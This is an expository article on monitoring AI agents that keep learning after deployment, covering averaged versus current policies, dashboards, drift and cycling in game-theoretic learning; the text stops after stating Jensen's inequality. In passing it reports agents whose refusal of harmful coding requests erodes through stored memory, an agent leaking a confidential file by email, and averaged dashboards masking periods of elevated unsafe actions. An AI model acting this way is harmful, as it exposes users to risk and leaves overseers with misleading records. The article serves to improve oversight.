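# Averaged Behaviour and Current Behaviour in Monitoring AI Agents That Keep Learning

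## Averaged behaviour, current behaviour and what it means for an agent to keep learning

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks through actions such as running code, sending messages or querying a database. Some agents keep learning after release, either because their developers retrain them on recent use or because the agents store notes on past tasks and consult them later. Either process changes how they act. Monitoring them is harder than monitoring a fixed program because the record used for monitoring comes from several versions of the agent.

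Suppose an operator allows an agent at most 1% unsafe actions. The agent acts equally often every week, but none of its actions are unsafe in odd weeks and 2% are unsafe in even weeks. A dashboard that shows the mean of the last two weeks reads a steady 1%. People who use the agent in an even week face twice the permitted risk, and the operator cannot tell from the dashboard which kind of week it is. Whether the agent has kept to its limit depends on whether the limit applies to the two-week average or to each week.

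### Policies, iterates and mixtures

A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which an agent chooses its actions. For an agent that runs on a language model, it is the behaviour that the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its instructions and its memory jointly fix. A learning algorithm produces a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_T$, one after each update. Each of these is an iterate, and the newest, $\pi_T$, is the last iterate or current policy. The average iterate is

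$$\bar{\pi}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t .$$

The average iterate gives each action in a given situation the average of the probabilities that the past policies gave it. If the agent always asked for permission under one policy and never did under the next, an agent following the average iterate of the two would ask half the time.

Much of the theory of learning in games concerns this average. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that the average can settle while the last iterate, "the real strategy played by the agents", cycles or moves chaotically.

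A mixture policy has the same formula as the average iterate, but to run it, one draws a single past policy at random and follows that policy throughout. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that one has to store every past policy, that the guarantees hold only in expectation over the draw, and that the policy drawn may be a bad one. Practitioners therefore deploy the final policy instead, to which the guarantees do not apply. For a single decision, drawing a policy and then an action gives the same probabilities as the average iterate, but over several decisions the probabilities can differ.

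### Three meanings of "the average"

Write $V(\pi)$ for the expected outcome of running policy $\pi$, for instance the share of tasks that end in harm. People then use "the average" for any of these:

- the mean of past policies, $\bar{\pi}_T$, which is itself a policy;
- the mean of past outcomes, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t V(\pi_t)$, which is a number, and the one that operational records supply;
- the outcome that the mean policy would produce, $V(\bar{\pi}_T)$.

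The two numbers agree when outcomes are linear in the policy. If each task involves one decision and each action $a$ has a fixed harm $c(a)$, then $V(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a)$, so computing $V$ for the mean policy gives the same result as averaging $V$ over the individual policies. For example, the mean policy of the agent with the alternating weeks acts unsafely 1% of the time, which is also the mean of its weekly rates.

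Most agents take several steps per task, and linearity generally fails for them. *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a small example in which the agent earns a reward only if it takes one particular action in the first state and another in the second, so its chance of success is the product of two probabilities. One policy takes the two actions with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, the other with 3/4 and 1/4. Each succeeds in 3/16 of its runs, so the mean outcome is 3/16. The mean policy takes each action half the time and succeeds in 1/4 of its runs, more often than either original policy. If one policy instead used 3/4 for both actions and the other 1/4 for both, the mean outcome would be 5/16, which is higher than the mean policy's unchanged 1/4. An operator therefore cannot work out the mean outcome from the mean policy alone.

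There is a way to build one policy that does reproduce the mean outcome. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) sets it out using occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\rho^{\pi}(s,a)$ records how often policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and outcomes are linear in it. One averages the occupancy measures of the past policies to get $\bar{\rho}$, and reads a policy back off:

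$$\bar{\pi}(a\mid s)=\frac{\bar{\rho}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\bar{\rho}(s,a')} .$$

This weights each past policy by how often it reached the state in question. In the example, the first policy reaches the second state in a quarter of its runs and the second policy in three quarters, so the second policy's behaviour there counts three times as much. The combined policy takes the rewarded action in that state with probability 3/8 instead of 1/2, and its success rate is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac38=\tfrac{3}{16}$, as it should be. Some authors call this construction the "average iterate". For example, *ReLOAD* (2023), a paper on learning under constraints, averages occupancy measures. A convergence theorem about "the average" may refer to either kind of average, so it is worth checking which.

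The mean of past outcomes also equals the expected outcome of the mixture policy, as *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) notes for any expected cost. If the tasks have stayed the same, a dashboard's long-run mean therefore estimates how an agent would do if it drew one of its past versions at random for each task. The agent in service instead runs $\pi_T$, and $V(\pi_T)$ can lie well above or below that mean.

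Dashboards commonly summarise past outcomes in one of three ways. Let $u_t$ be the observed share of unsafe actions in period $t$. The all-time mean, the rolling window of length $w$ and the exponentially weighted mean are

$$A_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t,\qquad W_T=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=T-w+1}^{T}u_t,\qquad E_T=r\,u_T+(1-r)\,E_{T-1},\quad 0<r\le 1 .$$

The third is the form that the software company SAS gives in its documentation for the *EWMACHART Statement*. It puts weight $r(1-r)^k$ on the reading from $k$ periods ago, so older readings count for less but are never dropped entirely. Roberts introduced the method in industrial quality control in 1959, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. The three summaries react to a change at different speeds, but each is a mean of past outcomes.

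### What can change in a deployed agent

The picture of learning as a change of weights is too narrow for present-day agents. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the policy as a function of four components, $\theta=(\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$: the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow that ties them together. After task $i$, with its record of actions $\tau_i$ and feedback $r_i$, an update rule $f$ produces the next version,

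$$\theta_{i+1}=f(\theta_i,\tau_i,r_i),$$

and it may alter any one of the four or several at once. Memory alone can matter a great deal. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks and left its weights untouched. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate on a benchmark of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

Not everyone counts this as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights during use, which it says have not yet reached frontier models at scale. It treats memory and document retrieval separately because an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This is a good reason to separate the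 two for repair, but the distinction matters less for monitoring, because users see different behaviour when an agent's refusal rate nearly halves, whichever component changed.

Operators and model providers also change agents by hand. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes into layers. In the model layer, a provider may retrain the weights or compress them to reduce running costs. In the system layer, it may edit the standing instructions, safety filters, document retrieval, tool access, or the routing that decides which model answers. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its programming interface, and switches from one model to another mid-session. Providers make many of these changes without changing the model's name. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used the identifier "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model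 behind it several times. Two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined published a central list of which dated version each such name currently referred to.

An agent's policy can depend on its settings as well as its weights. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when up to three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money therefore changes the policy without any learning taking place.

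### Change across updates, and the other "drift"

The literature of 2026 uses the word "drift" for at least two phenomena. Here it means a change in the policy from before an update to after it. Kaplan uses "disposition drift" in this way, for a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

Other authors use "drift" for an agent that goes astray within a single task. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, give the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each step looks acceptable, but the sequence is a data leak. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" for a temporary subgoal that crowds out the overall goal, as when an agent keeps searching for information it already has. Neither kind of drift requires the policy to change.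 Dhodapkar and Pishori tested one language model, Claude Sonnet, in 357 task runs. It committed a violation in all 100 runs of research and communication tasks but in only 2 of 67 runs of code debugging. These rates are properties of one fixed policy, so averaging over runs is the right way to measure them.

Giving the agent a fresh task usually separates the two senses. Odd behaviour that vanishes once the agent starts again with an empty context was confined to the earlier task, while a change in policy would persist. The distinction is less clear when agents carry their history forward. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that agents which held to their goal under pressure often abandoned it when given the context of a weaker agent that had already strayed. A system that stores old transcripts as memory could turn a lapse within one task into a lasting change of policy in the same way.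 The "agent drift" that Rath (2026) models purely in simulation in *Agent Drift* is also hard to classify, because the weights stay fixed while behaviour degrades over interaction histories of up to 1,847 steps.

A policy can change across updates in two ways. It can cycle, repeatedly returning close to where it was, like the agent with the alternating weeks, or it can drift in the strict sense, moving away and not coming back. Shao and colleagues recorded an example of drift when they tested two models every ten steps through 200 steps of self-training and found that safety trended downward.

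A measure from *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, helps to show the difference. It compares consecutive versions of a system by the share of requests that they handle differently:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a human. (A change in the content of an answer escapes it if the type stays the same.) Imagine one agent that switches its handling of the same 5% of requests back and forth every week, and another that changes its handling of a new 5% every week and keeps the changes. For both, $D_{t,t+1}$ is 5% each week. Compared with their first versions after ten weeks, the cycling agent differs on nothing and the drifting agent on half of all requests. A comparison of neighbouring versions thus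 detects movement but not its direction, and telling a cycle from drift takes comparisons over longer gaps. Long averages have nearly the opposite weakness. Lasting drift in the rate of unsafe actions shows up in them sooner or later, but a regular cycle can leave them flat forever.

### Why people average at all

People still average over time because single periods are noisy. Suppose the agent with the 1% limit takes 100 actions a week, and each action always has a 1% chance of being unsafe. It will have no unsafe actions in more than a third of weeks and exactly two in nearly a fifth. A steady agent could therefore easily produce a reading of 0% followed by one of 2%. At 10,000 actions a week, the same two readings would be very unlikely to arise by chance, since a steady agent would have about 100 unsafe actions a week, give or take 10.

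Tests that use a fixed list of questions have the same problem. Kaplan argues that nobody can tell whether a rise in a model's misalignment rate from 0.4% to 0.9% is a real change without knowing how much two runs of an unchanged model would differ. In an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Kaplan cites, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Averaging $n$ independent readings reduces this random error by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, provided they all come from the same policy.

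The need is greater for serious failures because they are rare. An agent that fails once in 10,000 actions and takes 1,000 a week will show no failure in about nine weeks out of ten. An operator has to pool months of records to estimate the rate, and if the agent kept learning, those records come from many policies. Asking the current version many questions at once avoids this mixing. With 180 questions on topics such as whether a model seeks resources beyond its task, Kaplan could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. That method would catch the agent with the alternating weeks only if its swings were somewhat larger, and it is far too imprecise to detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 actions.

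## Why learning agents can settle on average while their policies keep cycling

Ordinary learning algorithms can produce a pattern like the alternating weeks in the previous section, with no fault in the code, when an agent adapts to others that are adapting to it. Learning theorists study this with repeated games, in which each player's payoff depends on what the others choose. The best-understood case is the zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It also has practical uses. Cai and colleagues note that developers have trained programs for Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy by self-play, and that some methods of aligning language models with human feedback treat the task as a two-player zero-sum game.

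### What low regret guarantees

Suppose two players meet for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the first uses policy $p_t$ and the second uses $q_t$, both lists of probabilities over actions. A matrix $M$ gives the first player's payoff for each pair of actions, so the first player expects $p_t^\top M q_t$ and the second expects to lose the same amount. Regret measures how much worse a player did in total than the best single fixed action would have done against the same opponent:

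$$R_1(T)=\max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p^\top M q_t-\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^\top M q_t,\qquad
R_2(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^\top M q_t-\min_{q}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^\top M q .$$

A learner is no-regret if its regret per round, $R(T)/T$, tends to zero. Many simple algorithms achieve this against any opponent, with total regret growing no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. No algorithm can guarantee slower growth in the worst case.

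At a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing policy alone. The duality gap says how far a pair of policies is from one, by adding up what the two players could gain by best responses:

$$\mathrm{gap}(p,q)=\max_{p'}\,p'^\top M q-\min_{q'}\,p^\top M q' .$$

It is zero exactly at equilibrium. To connect it with regret, add $R_1(T)$ and $R_2(T)$. The payoffs that the players actually received appear once with each sign and cancel. Because payoffs are linear in each policy, the sum of $p^\top M q_t$ over all rounds is $T$ times $p^\top M\bar q_T$, where $\bar q_T$ is the average iterate, and the same goes for the other player. Dividing by $T$ leaves

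$$\frac{R_1(T)+R_2(T)}{T}=\max_{p}\,p^\top M\bar q_T-\min_{q}\,\bar p_T^\top M q=\mathrm{gap}(\bar p_T,\bar q_T).$$

If both players in a zero-sum game are no-regret learners, their average policies approach equilibrium. Cai and colleagues credit this result to Freund and Schapire (1999) and also prove it for networks of zero-sum games.

Reordering the rounds changes neither the sums in the proof nor the gap of the average, so the proof guarantees nothing about the last iterate. The guarantee holds equally for a pair of learners whose policies swung widely early on and then settled, and for a pair still swinging in round $T$.

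Dynamic regret is a stricter measure that does respond to the swings. It compares the learner with the best action in each round separately, instead of one fixed action for the whole record. By the same cancellation, the two players' dynamic regrets add up to the sum of $\mathrm{gap}(p_t,q_t)$ over all rounds. If both regrets are small, the policies the players actually used were mostly close to equilibrium. But as Cai and colleagues point out, no algorithm can guarantee small dynamic regret against an arbitrary opponent, because the opponent can change unpredictably.

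### Matching pennies, round by round

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The second player wins a point from the first if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play 50:50, since an opponent could exploit any lean towards heads or tails.

Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. The second player's expected payoff is then $4xy$. The first player does better by moving $x$ in the direction opposite to the sign of $y$, and the second by moving $y$ towards the sign of $x$. If they take turns, each making a small step of size $\eta$ in the better direction (with the factor 4 absorbed into $\eta$), the updates are

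$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x' .$$

If $\eta=0.1$ and play starts at $x=0.4$, $y=0$, the first player initially shows heads 90% of the time and the second player 50%. The second player moves towards heads to match. As it does, the first moves towards tails to avoid matching, the second follows, and the first returns to heads.

| Round | First player: chance of heads | Second player: chance of heads | Second player: mean over all earlier rounds |
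|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | – |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 31 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 47 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 63 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,021 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Each player's chance of heads swings between about 0.1 and 0.9 every 63 rounds, and the swings do not shrink. The mean settles anyway, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. The first update rearranges to $y=(x-x')/\eta$. Summed over the rounds, every $x$ except the first and last appears once with each sign, so

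$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}y_t=\frac{x_0-x_T}{\eta}.$$

Since $x$ always lies between about −0.4 and 0.4, the sum of $y$ never exceeds about 8 in size, however long the game lasts. The average of $y$ is within about 0.008 of zero after 1,000 rounds, and within about 0.0008 after 10,000. The second update gives a similar bound for $x$. The average is small because the learner keeps cycling around zero, but it would be just as small if the learner had settled there.

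The swings persist because each pair of updates leaves $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ unchanged, as substituting the two formulas shows. Here the value is 0.16, so $(x,y)$ travels round an ellipse that is almost a circle of radius 0.4 and never converges to the equilibrium at its centre. The duality gap for this game is $2|x|+2|y|$. A single round is worth one point, and the gap for the policies in use never falls below 0.8. For the average policies, the gap is below 0.03 after 1,000 rounds.

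This example is a case of a more general result. In *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved that players who take turns in this way keep returning close to where they began in any two-player zero-sum game, provided the steps are not too large. Their proof puts no limits on the size of $x$ and $y$, but it still applies here because the orbit stays inside the range of valid probabilities. They also showed that a player's total regret stays bounded whatever the opponent does, and that it depends only on the player's first and last policies. An excellent regret score therefore doesn't show what the learner did in between.

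### Why the cycling is not special to pennies

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that a whole family of standard algorithms behaves like this. The family's name is follow-the-regularized-leader. Each player $i$ keeps a score $s_i$ for every action, equal to what that action would have earned so far, and plays

$$p_i=\arg\max_{p}\left\{\langle s_i,p\rangle-h_i(p)\right\}.$$

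The first term favours actions with high scores. The second, the regularizer, is a convex penalty that discourages the player from putting all its weight on one action too soon. If the penalty is negative entropy, the rule becomes multiplicative weights, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its score. A quadratic penalty gives a form of gradient descent. Mertikopoulos and colleagues let the scores change continuously, which makes regret per unit of time fall as $1/t$, faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$, the guaranteed rate for step-by-step versions.

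The proof has three parts. It first follows a cloud of different starting scores as it evolves, measuring each action's score relative to that of a benchmark action. How fast a player's scores change depends on what the opponent is doing, and not directly on the player's own policy. This implies that the cloud may stretch and bend but keeps its volume, so it cannot shrink to a point.

That alone would not stop the scores from running off to infinity while the policies settled. So the second part finds a constant of motion, the counterpart of the ellipse in the pennies example:

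$$G=\sum_{i}\left[h_i^*(s_i)-\langle s_i,p_i^*\rangle\right].$$

Here $p_i^*$ is the player's equilibrium policy and $h_i^*(s_i)$ is the maximum value of the expression in the choice rule. The rate of change of $G$ is how much more the players' current policies earn than their equilibrium policies would have, summed over both players. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium (one that gives every action some probability), this sum is always zero, so $G$ is constant and the score differences stay bounded.

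Henri Poincaré published a theorem in 1890, in his work on the motion of three bodies, showing that a system which preserves volume and stays bounded will, from almost every starting point, return arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. This behaviour, called Poincaré recurrence, prevents the system from settling down.

In matching pennies under multiplicative weights, the constant of motion is $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are now the two players' chances of heads. If the players start at $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, it equals 0.0225. Whenever the first player passes through 50:50, the second must then be at 10% or 90%, so play covers the same range as it did with gradient steps, even though the algorithm is quite different.

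The theorem holds for zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, in continuous time. It still holds if the players use different regularizers or their payoffs are rescaled, and it extends to networks of players who compete in pairs. In a two-player zero-sum game without an interior equilibrium, the probability of playing any action that no equilibrium uses gradually falls toward zero, and the policies then cycle among the remaining actions. They converge only when the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomness.

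Recurrence is weaker than regular repetition, because the theorem sets no limit on how long the policy takes to return. In matching pennies it returns once per cycle, but in a game with many actions a close return may take longer than any log an operator keeps, and the cycle would be hard to tell from drift in that log.

### When both players update at once

Real algorithms move in steps, and players often update at the same time. In the pennies example, this means replacing $y'=y+\eta x'$ with $y'=y+\eta x$. Then $x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$, so each round takes the pair slightly further from equilibrium. This happens because the continuous path is a circle, and a finite step along a tangent to a circle always ends outside it. From the same starting point with $\eta=0.1$, one player is showing the same face every time within 50 rounds.

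Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that this outward movement occurs throughout the follow-the-regularized-leader family, in networks as well as pairs, and even when the players shrink their steps over time. Work by Cheung and Piliouras, which Bailey and colleagues cite, found that the motion is formally chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that if the players learn from the actions they randomly draw, their policies may leave a region around an interior equilibrium and take, in expectation, infinitely long to return. Exact recurrence is thus an idealisation, and more realistically the policies spiral outwards and then travel around the extremes.

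Agents' average policies can converge while their current policies keep cycling. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, analysed simultaneous gradient descent with a fixed step size in two-player, two-action games with one interior equilibrium. From some round onwards, at least one player is always using a single action with certainty. Total regret nevertheless grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average policies converge exactly to equilibrium. Regret grows this slowly because each lap of the cycle adds a limited amount of it, and $T$ rounds contain only about $\sqrt{T}$ laps. The laps get longer because each one adds a fixed amount to the players' distance from equilibrium, measured in scores, and the time a lap takes is proportional to that distance.

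The average settles more slowly when laps lengthen, because the newest lap is always the longest. In the alternating version every lap lasts 63 rounds, so after $T$ rounds the distortion from an unfinished lap falls as $1/T$. In the simultaneous version the newest lap lasts about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, so the distortion falls only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. In some games laps lengthen in proportion to $T$, and the distortion never fades.

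### Beyond zero-sum games

Most interactions between deployed agents are not zero-sum. Two delivery agents may both lose from a traffic jam, and two pricing agents may both profit from high prices. The proof above fails for these interactions at the cancellation step, because the players' payoffs do not add up to zero. A weaker result still holds. If all players are no-regret learners, the record of how often each combination of actions occurred approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

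A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions under which no player would expect to gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. This is in effect the no-regret condition applied to the record of play. The set of such distributions is often large, and *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) stresses that the record approaches the set but need not approach any one distribution in it.

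Some points in the set are unreasonable. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) showed in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning that for each one, some other action is better whatever the other players do. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) give a version with two players and four actions in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*. The first player's payoffs are below, and the second player's are the mirror image.

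| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **D** | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Action A beats B by 1/3 in every column, and C beats D by the same amount. If both players choose B in half of the rounds and D in the other half, always together, each earns 2/3 per round. A player who had used A throughout would have earned 1 when the opponent chose B and 0 when it chose D, or 1/2 on average, and C throughout would also have earned 1/2. Regret is therefore −1/6 per round, even though the player could have earned 1/3 more in every round by using A in place of B and C in place of D. Regret does not reflect this because it compares the player only with fixed actions, and the better alternative changes from round to round. Dynamic regret, which allows for that change, would be 1/3 per round.

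The example limits what one can infer from a good regret score, but it does not predict what learners will do. Boone and Mertikopoulos note that players who learn independently by regularized methods cannot end up choosing only the pairs (B, B) and (D, D), because this would require them to coordinate their switches. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm proved in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (2014) that dominated actions die out in the continuous-time versions of these methods, exponentially fast under multiplicative weights and in finite time under the quadratic penalty. The next section covers milder forms of the problem that do occur in models of routing and pricing.

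In some games even the averages keep moving. Lloyd Shapley published the classic example in 1964, using fictitious play, a rule by which each player chooses the best response to the opponent's past frequencies. Each player has three actions. In the form that *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives, the payoffs are

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

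The first player scores by choosing the same action as the second. The second scores by playing 2 against 1, 3 against 2 or 1 against 3. In the only equilibrium, both play each action a third of the time. Under fictitious play, they cycle instead. From (1, 1), the second player moves to 2, the first follows to 2, the second moves to 3, and so on through six combinations and back to (1, 1).

A player switches only once the opponent's new action outweighs the opponent's entire past record. The longer the record, the longer this takes, and Shapley showed that the runs on each combination of actions grow exponentially. If each run were twice as long as the one before, the latest would always make up about half of the record, and the overall frequencies would move every time the players switched. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) ran a game of this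 type for 100,000 rounds, after which the first player's frequencies were 31%, 60% and 9% and the second player's were 73%, 23% and 4%, far from the equilibrium values. The paper's main argument, however, is that random starts can let fictitious play reach equilibrium.

Learning rules other than fictitious play also produce this pattern. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reviews work showing that multiplicative weights and its continuous-time version converge to the same six-step cycle, and that a three-player game due to Jordan, with two actions per player, has one as well. Regret can still be low while play cycles. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* proves that under continuous-time fictitious play, the joint record of play always converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In Shapley's game, the record keeps moving within that set.

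### Policies that do settle

Learning does not always cycle. Results for regularized learning show that the current policy is attracted to strict Nash equilibria and no others. A Nash equilibrium is strict if any player who changed strategy alone would do worse. Everyone driving on the left is a strict equilibrium. The 50:50 equilibrium in matching pennies is not strict, because a player facing a 50:50 opponent has the same expected payoff whatever it does, and so has no incentive to return to 50:50 after moving away.

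Strict equilibria never involve randomness, because a player who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them. Boone and Mertikopoulos summarise a line of earlier work that reached the same conclusion for many algorithms in the family: a single combination of policies is stable and attracts nearby ones if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. (Some algorithms with modified updates do reach mixed equilibria in zero-sum games, and a later section covers them.)

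Their theorem extends this from points to sets. Given a set of actions for each player, the policies that use only those actions are stable and attracting exactly when the set is closed under better replies, meaning that any player who steps outside it alone loses by doing so. Once the players are near such a set, they converge to it quickly. Multiplicative weights with a constant step size approaches it geometrically, and the versions based on the quadratic penalty reach it in a finite number of steps. Within the set, however, the policies may keep cycling. In matching pennies, the smallest such set contains every action, so the theorem doesn't rule out any policy.

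This offers a rough way to judge in advance whether an agent's current policy is likely to settle. When each party has one clearly best action given what the others do, as when agents agree on a common file format, ordinary learning can settle on those actions, and the average and current policies will then converge. When a party does worse by being predictable, as with a fraudster and a fraud filter, there is usually no such strict equilibrium to settle on, so a steady average is weak evidence that the policy has stopped changing.

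### Cycling in people

Human players in laboratory experiments with rock-paper-scissors show the same difference between average and current behaviour. Equilibrium theory predicts that each player uses each action a third of the time, in no particular order.

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, recruited 360 students at Zhejiang University and divided them into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds. Players were randomly paired within their group each round and received cash based on their score. A tie paid 1, a loss paid nothing, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. The experimenters dropped one group whose members rarely changed their action.

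Across the other 354 players, the average frequencies were 36% rock, 33% paper and 32% scissors, close to equilibrium. To look for cycles, Wang and colleagues plotted the number of group members choosing each action in a round as a point in a triangle, then added up the angles the point turned around the centre. Random play would produce no net rotation in the long run, but the groups tended to go from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. The average speed ranged from 0.018 turns per round (one turn every 56 rounds) where a win paid 100 to 0.031 (one every 32 rounds) where it paid 1.1 or 4. It was significantly above zero at all five payoff levels and slightly higher in the second half of the session than in the first, so the cycling was not dying out. The cycling was also weak and noisy, and 11 of the 59 groups showed a small net rotation in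 the opposite direction.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, found much stronger cycles when people could adjust continuously. They ran 11 sessions, each with eight students playing against the group's average mixture of actions in three-minute periods. An on-screen coloured map showed which mixtures would currently pay best. In some conditions players could change their mixture at any moment, either instantly or by moving slowly towards a target. In others they chose once every nine seconds. All three payoff tables had the same equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. Theory predicted that learning would converge to this equilibrium in the "stable" game and cycle permanently in the two "unstable" games, in opposite directions from each other.

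Cason and colleagues counted how often the group's mixture crossed a line drawn from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle. Wang, Zhu and Xu later found two mistakes in the counting algorithm (*A Comment on “Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game”*, 2013), so the table uses their corrected crossing counts and the original averages.

| Game and condition | Average rock / paper / scissors | Crossings per period, anticlockwise / clockwise |
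|---|---|---|
| Stable, continuous, instant | 23% / 27% / 50% | 25.2 / 5.5 |
| Stable, continuous, slow | 24% / 27% / 50% | 9.4 / 0.8 |
| Unstable, continuous, slow | 23% / 28% / 49% | 8.2 / 0.0 |
| Unstable (reversed), continuous, slow | 30% / 24% / 46% | 0.3 / 8.5 |
| Stable, one choice every nine seconds | 25% / 32% / 43% | 1.0 / 1.0 |

In the first three rows, the averages are within about three percentage points of equilibrium while the group circles it in a consistent direction. The cycles in the stable game were unexpected, and although they usually shrank from the first period to the last, the group's mixture stayed around 0.1 away from equilibrium even in later periods. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjust in steps large enough to sustain a cycle that smaller steps would damp.

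Statistical tests rejected an exact match between the averages and the equilibrium frequencies in every condition, and in the unstable games the averages deviated in the direction that theory predicts for the time average of a permanent cycle. For the reversed game that prediction is 31%, 24% and 45%, very near the observed figures. An analyst who already had a model of the cycle could have found a trace of it in the averages, but the deviation is small and does not show which phase of the cycle the group is in.

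The last row is in dispute. Cason and colleagues concluded that the stable game shows no clear cycles when players choose at fixed intervals, which agreed with earlier experiments. Wang, Zhu and Xu argued that it does cycle, but around a different point. They also found no significant rotation when they used the corrected algorithm and drew the line from the equilibrium, but they did find it after searching for other places to draw the line. This weakens their evidence, because searching many positions makes a significant result easier to obtain by chance. The position they chose for the condition in the last row, at 40% paper, is also some way from the observed average of 32%. The larger experiment of 2014, with 300 rounds per group, is better evidence of cycling under fixed rounds.

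The students' policies may not have been changing. Wang, Xu and Zhou reproduced the observed cycling speeds with a model in which every player follows one fixed rule, repeating or switching with probabilities that depend only on whether the last round was a win, a tie or a loss. With the probabilities measured in the experiment, the model predicts between 0.017 and 0.035 turns per round. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review, adds that the group can cycle in this model even if individuals are equally likely to switch in either direction, and that the fixed rule may be the product of learning that the model leaves out. A cycle in an agent's logged actions could therefore come from a changing policy or from a constant policy that reacts to recent events. Testing saved versions of the agent in the same situations, with the same recent history, would distinguish the two.

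## Average conduct that looks normal while average harm is high

If harm rises in proportion to the share of unsafe actions, the agent whose share alternates from week to week does as much harm over two weeks as one whose share stays at 1%.

Many harms grow faster than the share of unsafe actions. Suppose the operator's staff can catch and reverse unsafe actions up to 1% of the week's total actions. If 1% of the agent's actions are unsafe every week, staff reverse them all. If the share alternates between 0% in odd weeks and 2% in even weeks, its average is still 1%, but unreversed unsafe actions make up 1% of the total in even weeks and 0.5% on average.

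This is a case of Jensen's inequality. If $x_t$ is the behaviour in period $t$, $\bar x$ its average and $h(x)$ the harm it causes, then for any convex $h$ (one whose graph bends upwards)

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h(x_t)\;\ge\;h(\bar x).$$

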